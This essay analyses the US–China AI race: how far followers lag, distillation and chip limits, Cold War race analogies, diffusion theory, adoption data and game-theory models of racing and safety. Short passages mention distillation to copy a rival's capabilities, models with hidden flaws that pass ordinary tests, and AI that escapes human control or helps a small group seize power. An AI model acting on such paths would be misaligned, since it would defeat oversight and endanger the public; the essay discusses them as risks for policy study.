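Followers have an easier task because someone has already shown what works. Published papers help them avoid repeating the leader's failed experiments, and engineers who change employers bring knowledge that was never published. Open weights let a company start from a rival's finished model. Sometimes followers can work out enough from the product alone. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing how it made them, and DeepSeek's R1 reached the same level 130 days later.

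The most disputed route is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers collected from a stronger one. It needs only an ordinary customer's access, whereas stealing a model means breaking into the leader's computers and copying the weights. Unlike theft, which yields the entire model at once, distillation captures only what the model reveals in its answers. The leader can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts or hiding the model's reasoning.

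American laboratories have long accused Chinese ones of distilling their models. The columnist She Zongming (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that by the autumn of 2026 three US security agencies had made the same accusation and OpenAI had published its first report on countering distillation. Chinese companies released few notable models in the two months after American defences tightened, and many people took this as confirmation of the accusation. She Zongming thinks Kimi K3.1 Pro proves them wrong, because Moonshot improved its model despite the defences. Moonshot had also said that Kimi K3's gains came from new architecture, not copying.

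Neither argument proves much. K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with further training, and Moonshot could have used answers that it or somebody else had collected before the defences were in place. A better architecture also makes a model cheaper to train on any data, including distilled data. But if Chinese progress had depended entirely on distillation, a model this close to the frontier should not have appeared so soon after the crackdown. The two quiet months are weak evidence for the accusation, because companies release models irregularly.

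### What slows them down

Access to chips is the most obvious obstacle to catching up. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. American export controls account for part of the gap. A shortage of chips limits how large a model a company can train, how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve.

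Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may gain a lasting technical advantage by training models directly on feedback from their users. When people download a model and run it on their own machines, its developer gets much less of that feedback and earns less from those users.

The effect of secrecy is harder to measure, but the leaders evidently think it works. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the reason, which was to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic may have been overcautious, but it would have little reason to hide such details if rivals could not use them.

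### Whether a faster leader speeds up its followers

If followers mostly copy the leader, they speed up when the leader does, because they have more to copy. Acceleration by the leader would then widen the gap in capability without lengthening the time followers take to catch up.

Some arithmetic makes this testable. Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader and both improve at the same pace, until the leader doubles its pace and the follower does not. The lag stays the same for the first three months, because the follower is still matching progress the leader made at its old pace. After that, the lag grows by half a month every month. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from about October 2025, so if followers had kept to their old pace, a three-month lag would have grown to eight and a half months by December 2026.

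The lag hasn't grown. Raschka's figure for December is about three months, and the British institute, which uses its own tests, found that the lag in hacking was about the same as in July. Epoch's average of four months for early 2026 can't show whether the followers sped up, because the lag would have had little time to grow by then even if they hadn't. METR's estimate covers only one company, and the frontier as a whole may have sped up less.

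The followers have sped up, probably by a good deal, but the cause is uncertain. They may have copied faster, bought more chips, or used AI agents in their own research. Some of those agents may well be American, in which case the leader is speeding up its followers by selling to them.

### Two readings of a short lag

Critics of the race framing can point out that no developer has kept a capability to itself for long. By Epoch's figures, Chinese models have never been more than 14 months behind the leading models since 2023, and the gap has usually been about seven months. This record offers little evidence that the one-to-two-year leads that Anthropic and Aschenbrenner want would last.

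Someone who believes in the race can use the same numbers to show that it is close. If a leader 93 days ahead took Aschenbrenner's six-month safety pause and the follower kept up its pace, the leader would lose first place about halfway through the pause.

The disagreement is mainly about that condition. If the leader slowed down, a follower that depended on its models and ideas would soon slow down too, while one that made its own discoveries would overtake it. Nobody has seen a follower do this, and Epoch AI credits every frontier model since 2023 to an American developer. Chinese companies have been good at matching what others have already achieved. They may be unable to go further, or they may lack only the chips to do so, and the evidence so far is consistent with both.

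Even a temporary lead can be useful. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, helped the makers of Firefox fix security bugs. By November, Bogaart and colleagues reported, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 had broken into six versions of the browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Defenders had a head start of several months, but they benefited only where they had used it.

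### If AI speeds up AI research

All these lags date from a period when people did most of the research, but that is changing quickly. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its model Claude has risen from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the difference. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's further finding that there was no sign yet of a bottleneck.

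Faster research makes each month of lag matter more. If research ran ten times as fast, a follower four months behind would lack progress that now takes more than three years. The leader would also have better AI models for doing research, and could keep them for its own use. Followers could then neither distil those models nor use them, so the lag might start to grow. This is the most credible way a short lead could become a lasting one.

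It depends on whether the acceleration feeds on itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links:

1. Better models do more and better research work.
2. That work adds to the total research effort, which also needs chips for experiments.
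3. More research effort produces better models.

Progress will keep accelerating only if the three links together are strong enough for each round of improvement to bring the next one sooner. Davidson thinks METR's evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first link, but helps less with the second, where a shortage of chips could still slow progress, and only a little with the third. He concludes that it "could go either way", but expects progress to become two or three times faster even without a runaway loop.

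If chips turn out to limit progress, followers might keep up in ideas while the country with the most chips stays ahead in practice. If chips are not the limit, the present lag gives little warning of a growing lead. By the arithmetic above, when followers are three months behind, a lead that began to grow in October 2026 would not be visible until January 2027, or later if the leader kept its best models to itself. Theft could cancel even a very large lead, since a thief who copied the weights of an automated researcher could run as many copies as the available chips allowed.

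## What earlier technology races and adoption data suggest

Analysts have only about three years of data on the lags between AI models. Earlier technology races are over, so historians can check how long each lead lasted and how well the competitors understood each other. Most cases people cite in arguments about AI come from the Cold War.

### How long the leads lasted

| Achievement | First | Second | Lag |
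|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Hydrogen device, loosely defined | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Full-range flight of an intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
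| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |

The American atomic monopoly lasted far longer than the three to eight months that now separate the best American and Chinese AI models. It might have lasted longer if Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had not passed the bomb's design to Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy, but the Soviet Union still had to build a whole industry to make the plutonium, whereas a stolen AI model would run at once on any suitable chips.

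The lag between the American and Soviet hydrogen bombs depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet device of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion and was about 25 times weaker than the American device of the year before. But the American device was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it. Each side could choose a definition that put it ahead, much as AI companies can choose benchmarks on which they lead.

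The nuclear monopoly gave the United States less leverage than one might expect. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, America had around 50 atomic bombs and he had none. President Truman sent an airlift and moved bombers to Britain, but Stalin kept the blockade going for almost eleven months. This counts against the idea that whoever gets a powerful technology first can dictate terms. The evidence is limited, because 50 early bombs could not have destroyed the Soviet Union, and Truman did not want to start another war. People who expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage also think it would turn into usable power much faster than the bomb did, and the Berlin case can't show whether they are right.

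### What the competitors believed

The United States started its atomic programme because it feared a German bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war and gave up control of the project, which shrank to research on a reactor. In November 1944 Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The following spring the mission reached the reactor, in a cellar at Haigerloch, and learned that it had never sustained a chain reaction.

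The United States began building the atomic bomb because it feared Germany would build one first, but learning that Germany had given up its bomb effort did very little to stop the work. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he heard the news. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered. By then the programme had cost $2 billion, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

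Americans then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet Union. In July 1949 the CIA named mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviets exploded one about eight weeks later.

The "missile gap" was another false alarm. After the Soviet missile test of 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Later evidence suggests that the Soviet Union had about four, while the United States had dozens. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.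 Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for being so far behind.

In the cases of the German bomb and the missile gap, Americans knew roughly what the rival could do but overestimated how hard it was trying. Their fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computers relied heavily on announced plans. With the Soviet bomb, they knew the rival was trying but underestimated its ability. The uncertainty about China and AGI looks more like the German and missile cases, because outsiders can test Chinese models but cannot see what Chinese leaders intend. This is a reason to be suspicious when someone infers from China's capability that it is racing to AGI, though the inference may still be right.

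### Sputnik and DeepSeek

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. President Eisenhower told reporters that it did not increase his worries about national security. He had some reason to be calm. An American army rocket flown in 1956 could probably have put a satellite into orbit if its last stage had carried fuel. Eisenhower also had secret photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he could not use them in public to answer his critics.

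Democrats saw a political opportunity. George Reedy, an aide to the Senate majority leader Lyndon Johnson, advised within two weeks that the issue could ruin the Republicans and make Johnson president. Johnson opened hearings in November and called many witnesses to testify about American weakness. In December a navy rocket carrying a satellite exploded on the launch pad in front of the press, adding to Eisenhower's political problems.

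The alarm led to a lot of public spending. Within a year Congress had created the space agency NASA and authorised about $1 billion for education, mainly in science, mathematics and languages. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from $40 million in 1958 to $134 million in 1959. The Pentagon set up the research agency that became DARPA. By 1966 NASA accounted for more than 4 per cent of federal spending. Much of this was worthwhile whether or not the Soviet Union was ahead, so an exaggerated race can still lead to good policy.

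DeepSeek's R1 matched an American model released 130 days earlier. That makes it more like America's first satellite, which went up 119 days after Sputnik, than like Sputnik itself, which did something no American had done. The investor Marc Andreessen therefore had the comparison the wrong way round when he called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in January 2025.

Washington also responded differently to DeepSeek's R1 than it had to Sputnik, which led to broad public investment in training people. Politicians drew opposing lessons from R1 about regulation and chip exports, but the government did not create an equivalent of NASA for AI or make a similar investment in training. The largest sums came from private companies, several of which had planned their spending before R1 appeared. In 2025 President Trump asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, and Congress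 refused most of the cut.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the assumption behind all these cases that being first is what matters. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and find uses in most industries. According to Ding, a country gains a lasting economic advantage by spreading such a technology through its whole economy, and who invented it matters less. He argues against the "leading sector" theory, in which a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new industries.

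The mechanism is education. A few brilliant researchers can invent a technology, but thousands of ordinary firms can use it only if they can hire competent engineers. Ding calls the schools and training that supply them "skill infrastructure". Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, go through his cases:

- In the first industrial revolution, Britain pulled ahead because it had many mechanics and engineers who could spread machinery from one trade to another. Some of them learned at night lectures in mechanics' institutes.
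- In the second, Germany had the star chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely and overtook Britain.
- In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and other new sectors. American firms put computers to use across more of the economy and had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

Japan's is the most useful case, because the leading-sector theory predicts a change of leadership there that never came.

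In Senate testimony titled *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) applied the idea to China. Ding took the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on many indicators, and sorted the indicators into two groups. Some, such as research spending by a country's top three firms, measure the capacity to invent, while others, such as links between businesses and universities, measure the capacity to spread inventions.

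| Average world rank (lower is better) | Innovation | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |

China nearly equals the United States at inventing technologies but ranks 20 places below it at spreading them. Ding calls this a "diffusion deficit", and in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) he compared it to the Soviet Union's in the 1960s. He also found that 159 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China.

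Part of China's drop in rank may come from the choice of indicators, since the United States also ranks 15 places lower on diffusion. The data are also old, from 2020 or earlier. For example, Ding cited slow adoption of industrial robots, but China now installs more than half of the world's new ones each year. His testimony also repeated a judgement that China was "years, not months" behind in language models, which DeepSeek overturned within 18 months. This does not refute his theory, because the judgement was about invention, but it does show that a well-informed sceptic underestimated China.

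Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international politics, thinks Ding's theory is better at explaining the past than guiding anyone now, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can partly predict this by counting how many different fields have patents that mention a technology. Drezner also criticizes the book for leaving out politics, including who loses when a technology spreads. Ding largely accepts that this needs more work.

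David Kang objects to the Japanese case because Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it could hardly have overtaken the American economy however well it used computers. China, by contrast, needs only a quarter of American output per head to match that economy. Ding answers that Japan's challenge was real, since its economy reached 71 per cent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, and China's is now at about 65 per cent. This is a fair reply about how close Japan came, but it does not rule out other explanations for why Japan then stalled, such as Kang's point that its governments put off economic reform.

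The most important objection in the case of AI comes from Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who ask whether it might drive its own diffusion by replacing workers. If an AI agent can install itself in a firm's systems and do the job, the firm needs fewer trained engineers, and Ding's main mechanism becomes much weaker. Better models would then also spread faster, so a lead in invention would matter more.

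Ding limits the theory to long-run economic growth. He told the senators that it had less bearing on military power, where it may be right to focus first on who invents a technology. Someone who expects AGI to bring a sudden military advantage can therefore accept his account of electricity and still think it matters who develops AGI first.

### Who is adopting AI faster

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) tracks the share that did, starting at 3.7 per cent in September 2023. Most of the apparent jump in November 2025 came from a change in the question, which had asked about using AI in "producing goods or services" and now asked about using it in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Bureau changed the wording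 again in October 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. This second change seems to have made little difference overall. In Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share for all businesses went from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent, though the share for health care and social assistance fell by three points.

Other counts give very different results. The Census paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) also weights firms by number of employees, which raises the share using AI because large firms use it more. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for an AI product. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four rich countries. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026)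 and People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026) give official figures for China. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gives Microsoft's estimates for the United States and China.

| What counts as adoption | Country | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business used AI to produce goods or services, late 2025 | US | About 10% | Tabarrok |
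| Business used AI in any function, November 2026 | US | 25% | Kent Applied |
| The same, weighted by employment, winter 2025–26 | US | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Business paid for AI, September 2026 | US | Over 50% | St. Louis Fed |
| Executive says the firm actively uses AI | US, UK, Germany, Australia | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Larger manufacturer uses AI, June 2026 | China | Over 30% | People's Daily |
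| Person uses generative AI, June 2026 | China | Over 50% | Xinhua |
| Working-age adult uses AI, Microsoft estimate | US | 26.3% | Campus Technology |
| Working-age adult uses AI, Microsoft estimate | China | 15.4% | Campus Technology |

Only the last two rows compare the countries by the same method, and they show the United States well ahead. But Microsoft bases its estimates partly on activity on Windows computers. It adjusts for other devices, but this must be hard to do accurately for China, where people do so much on their phones. China's official figure is more than three times Microsoft's estimate for the country, too large a gap for an average to be useful. The official figure is more recent, may include people who use AI only occasionally, and comes from a government with an interest in a large number.

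Microsoft's AI adoption ranking does not support calling either country the winner. In the second quarter of 2026, the United States ranked 21st in the world, with 33 per cent of working-age people using AI, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 70.1 per cent and Singapore second, though neither is generally seen as having won the AI race.

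Firms can also have AI without gaining much from it. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives who used AI did so for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Productivity gains took decades to arrive in Ding's historical cases, so his theory would predict weak results now. Results would also be weak if AI were a disappointment for most firms, and it is too early to tell which explanation is right.

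### American companies on Chinese models

The adoption figures treat the two countries as separate, but many American firms now run on Chinese AI. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, issued a joint report on the subject through the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details of three companies that they investigated:

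- Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models.
- Anysphere built the main model of its Cursor coding tool on one from Moonshot. This became public only when an outside developer recognised it.

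Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Anyone who measures the adoption race by sales would therefore miss them completely.

The sharing also goes the other way. Chinese developers can draw on their American rivals' work, which runners in an ordinary race cannot do. The chairmen repeat the accusation that Chinese developers distil American models, and they add that American firms sell training data to Chinese laboratories.

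The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment. That equipment was cheap and good enough for small American carriers, but Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build American alternatives. The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could drop most of the others almost at once. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer changes the terms for later versions. The chairmen's concern about tracing models is more convincing, since a company can adapt and rename a model until its customers can't tell where it came from.

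Chinese models also raise security concerns. A Chinese military tender in July called for DeepSeek's model in a cyber training facility, and a model that behaves well in ordinary tests might still have hidden flaws. Airbnb's choice is a loss of market share in the adoption race as David Sacks defines it, but on Ding's theory it may benefit the American economy, because a cheap model from any country helps American firms use AI.

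### Which comparison fits which race

The atomic bomb is the closest parallel to the race to AGI, since both involve a threshold that one side might cross first. But a bomb test is hard to mistake for anything else, and American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within days, whereas experts might argue for years about whether a particular system was AGI. The missile gap is a more useful parallel for military competition, mainly as an example of how rivals misjudge each other. Sputnik is most useful as an example of how politicians win funding. Electricity fits the race to adopt AI. It also fits the account of Beijing's aims that Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, gave Congress. In his view, those aims do not include AGI.

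This evidence proves little about AI. Most of the Cold War cases involve the same two governments within about 16 years, so they are hardly independent. If Sputnik counts as an underestimate, the cases include three overestimates of a rival and two underestimates, a split that could easily arise by chance. There is also no version of the 1940s without the Manhattan Project to compare against, so no one can see what haste achieved.

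The choice of cases matters even more. The United States put a stealth aircraft into service in 1983, and China did so only in 2017. An advocate who started with that example would conclude that a technological lead can last a generation. This lead may have lasted because stealth depends on years of experience in design and manufacture, which spies cannot steal. Chinese companies can download American open-weight models but still cannot make the best chips, so a country could have a short lead in models and a long one in chips.

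## What formal models say about racing and beliefs about rivals

In a mathematical model, unlike in history, a theorist can change one belief and keep everything else the same. This makes models useful for working out how race framing could make AI development more dangerous.

### How hostility raises the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number that stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

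A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much it minds a rival winning. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The two options are equally good when *s* = *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is above 1, because more caution would lose it the race and less would add risk with no benefit.

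With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 per cent.

| Leader's advantage *D* | Risk at *e* = 0.25 | Risk at *e* = 0.5 | Risk at *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The technology is the same in every column, so a framing that raises enmity raises the risk even if it has no effect on the technology. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but in this calculation only the follower's matters, because the leader cuts corners to stay ahead of a follower that is willing to take risks. If America leads, American talk of dominance adds to the danger when it makes Chinese leaders more afraid of an American victory, or when it convinces Americans that China will take any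 risk to prevent one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". A Chinese official who felt the same way about losing would have an *e* close to 1.

The table also supports part of Aschenbrenner's case, since a longer lead makes the leader safer. But the risk depends only on the ratio of *D* to *e*, so a campaign that doubled both America's lead and China's enmity would leave the risk unchanged.

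Nobody has measured *e* for a real government, and the model cannot show that speeches change it. Experiments can test whether they do, including laboratory studies in which people play a race game.

### When knowing more about a rival is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. To compare cases, they draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these average risks:

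| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest in every row, but most developers have some idea of how good they are, so the comparison between the other two columns is more useful. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a risk-taking team wins only if both are weak. When capabilities are public, a leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. As µ rises, it becomes rare for both teams to be weak, but close races remain fairly common.

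In the 2013 model, the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. If two states have performance levels *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))). The number *m* measures how much a performance advantage affects the chance of winning. When *m* is 0, each state has an even chance. As *m* becomes very large, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 1, as in the 2013 model.

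They find that public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is large and enmity is high. Otherwise it is safer, because states that discover they are far apart have less reason to cut corners, and states that discover they are close gain little by doing so when luck will probably decide the race anyway. In the case they plot, public information becomes the riskier of the two at *m* = 6, where a state that performs better by 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. In all versions of their model, higher enmity reduces safety.

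Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates were much firmer, and the American government was spending heavily and had become less cautious. This fits the theory, but by then the United States was also at war with Germany, which could by itself explain the hurry.

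Published test scores make the capabilities of released AI models fairly public. Even an accurate headline about China closing the gap could be dangerous if a lead of a few months would decide the race, but accurate comparisons should calm people down if such a lead matters little.

A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, a finding that Emery-Xu and colleagues credit to a 2021 study by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. The 2013 model can illustrate this. If enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3 but believes it is ahead by only 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.6. This raises the risk of disaster from 40 to 80 per cent.

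If the leader makes the opposite mistake and thinks it is ahead by 0.5, it chooses complete safety, and the follower overtakes it with a safety level of just under 0.7. The leader loses the race, but the risk of disaster is only about 30 per cent. At this level of enmity, the leader does better by its own values than if it had overestimated its rival, getting 0.35 on average instead of 0.2. At *e* = 1 the order reverses, and overestimating the rival is better for the leader, though still more dangerous for everybody else. This may be why frightened governments prefer to assume the worst about their rivals.

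*Safety Not Guaranteed*, the 2022 version of the Stafford model, assumes that both states can see each other's progress, so neither can overestimate the other. It examines when a state would deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. A very hostile follower that is not far behind will take that risk, and the danger to both states falls if it catches up. A moderately hostile or weak follower waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

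This partly contradicts the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a closer race between two teams that know each other's capabilities is never safer. The results differ because states in the later model learn to handle the technology as they advance, so a follower that catches up can compete with less risk. Which model fits AI better depends on how much of what a developer learns by building stronger AI systems also makes those systems safer.

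### More competitors and a nearer finish

In most models of this kind, adding competitors adds risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' public case, with µ and *e* both at 1, going from two teams to five raises the average risk from 67 to 83 per cent. Race framing usually leaves this out because it describes a contest between two countries instead of among all the laboratories trying to build AGI.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build AGI. Each divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe. As the number of companies grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the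 public policy school where two of the economists work, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The same economists find that if one company can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Advocates of racing tend to overlook this possibility. A promise alone would not be enough, because the company could gain by breaking it. A cautious government project could have a similar effect on private companies. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but in a market with few companies they can also make it safer, because each company can put more into both speed and safety.

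*To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model by Han and colleagues, is evolutionary, which means that players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best strategy. Players who follow safety procedures give up some of their payoff and move more slowly, while players who ignore them risk a disaster that hurts only themselves. Careful players therefore have less to fear from careless ones than in a model where everybody shares the disaster.

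Han and colleagues also distinguish between AI supremacy that is a few steps away and supremacy that is many steps away. When supremacy is close, the prize for arriving first is large compared with everything a player earns or spends on the way, so speed matters more. This suggests that race framing could also raise the risk by making AGI seem close. A player who believes AGI is two years away has more reason to skip precautions than one who expects it in twenty, even if their rivals are identical.

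### Whether the payoffs are those of a race

These models assume that winning is worth a great deal. Advocates of racing usually have a simpler model in mind, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The main alternative is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone, and a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare goes hungry.

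| What the two sides do | Your payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Your payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| You race, your rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| You hold back, your rival races | 0 | 0 |

The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of the two highest payoffs, but this changes the best strategy. In the stag hunt, it is best to hold back if your rival will, and to race if your rival will race.

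Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma in the table, which they attribute to people who favour racing to AGI, and argue that two of its numbers are too high. They first lower the payoff from 2 to 1 for the case where both sides race, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Aligning AI with its makers' intentions would prevent some of these, but it would not stop a government from starting a war to prevent its rival from getting AGI, or a small group from using obedient AI to seize power. Racing also leaves less time for laws and agreements against these dangers, and for safety research. If development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. AI that can do safety research might make up for some of this, as advocates of racing point out, but it would have to work on safety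 instead of on the next model.

The paper then lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring dominance. A country might need to be 15 capability levels ahead, rather than one, and a rival falling behind could steal the leader's models or attack its data centres. An intelligence explosion could create a gap that large, but would also make it more likely that no human controlled the result.

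Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that after these changes, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant. If the rival holds back, a player gets 3 whether it races or not, and if the rival races, the player gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A player who sees any chance that the rival will race therefore does better by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against giving the exact numbers much weight, and they mention that the table leaves out the possibility that human extinction could be far worse than a rival's victory. They also expect cooperation to bring further benefits, such as joint work on safety. If these raised the payoff for mutual restraint above 3, the game would be a stag hunt.

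Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, makes a more basic objection in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026). She argues that the hurry among companies and governments shows only what they are doing, not whether it is good for them. Most people infer from this hurry that AI is a race, but an event where chess champions play hard is not really a chess tournament if it gives prizes only for checkers. She compares AI developers to cities that are each dragging a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so the fact that other cities are doing it is a poor reason to do the same.

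People use the race to justify imposing risks on others, and to dismiss agreements as hopeless because rivals will never stop. Grace points out that both arguments work only if the incentives reward speed, and people hurrying doesn't show that they do. This seems right, and it applies to the evidence about China too, since a Chinese company rushing towards AGI might be making a mistake. But her Trojan horse comparison leaves out that an AI that escaped control could threaten everybody, whereas soldiers hidden in a horse are mainly a danger to the city that lets them in. Leaving your own horse outside protects you less if the soldiers in your neighbour's horse will come for you next. So a rival's racing isn't enough to show that we should race, but whether restraint is the better choice still depends on how the rival responds.

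### How expecting a race can start one

In a stag hunt, the better choice depends on how much you trust your rival to hold back. With the numbers in the table, if you think your rival will hold back with probability *q*, you can expect 4*q* from holding back and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 70 per cent should hold back. If speeches about an unstoppable enemy lower its estimate to 60 per cent, it should race. The rival then sees it racing and has good reason to race too, so both get 2 instead of 4.

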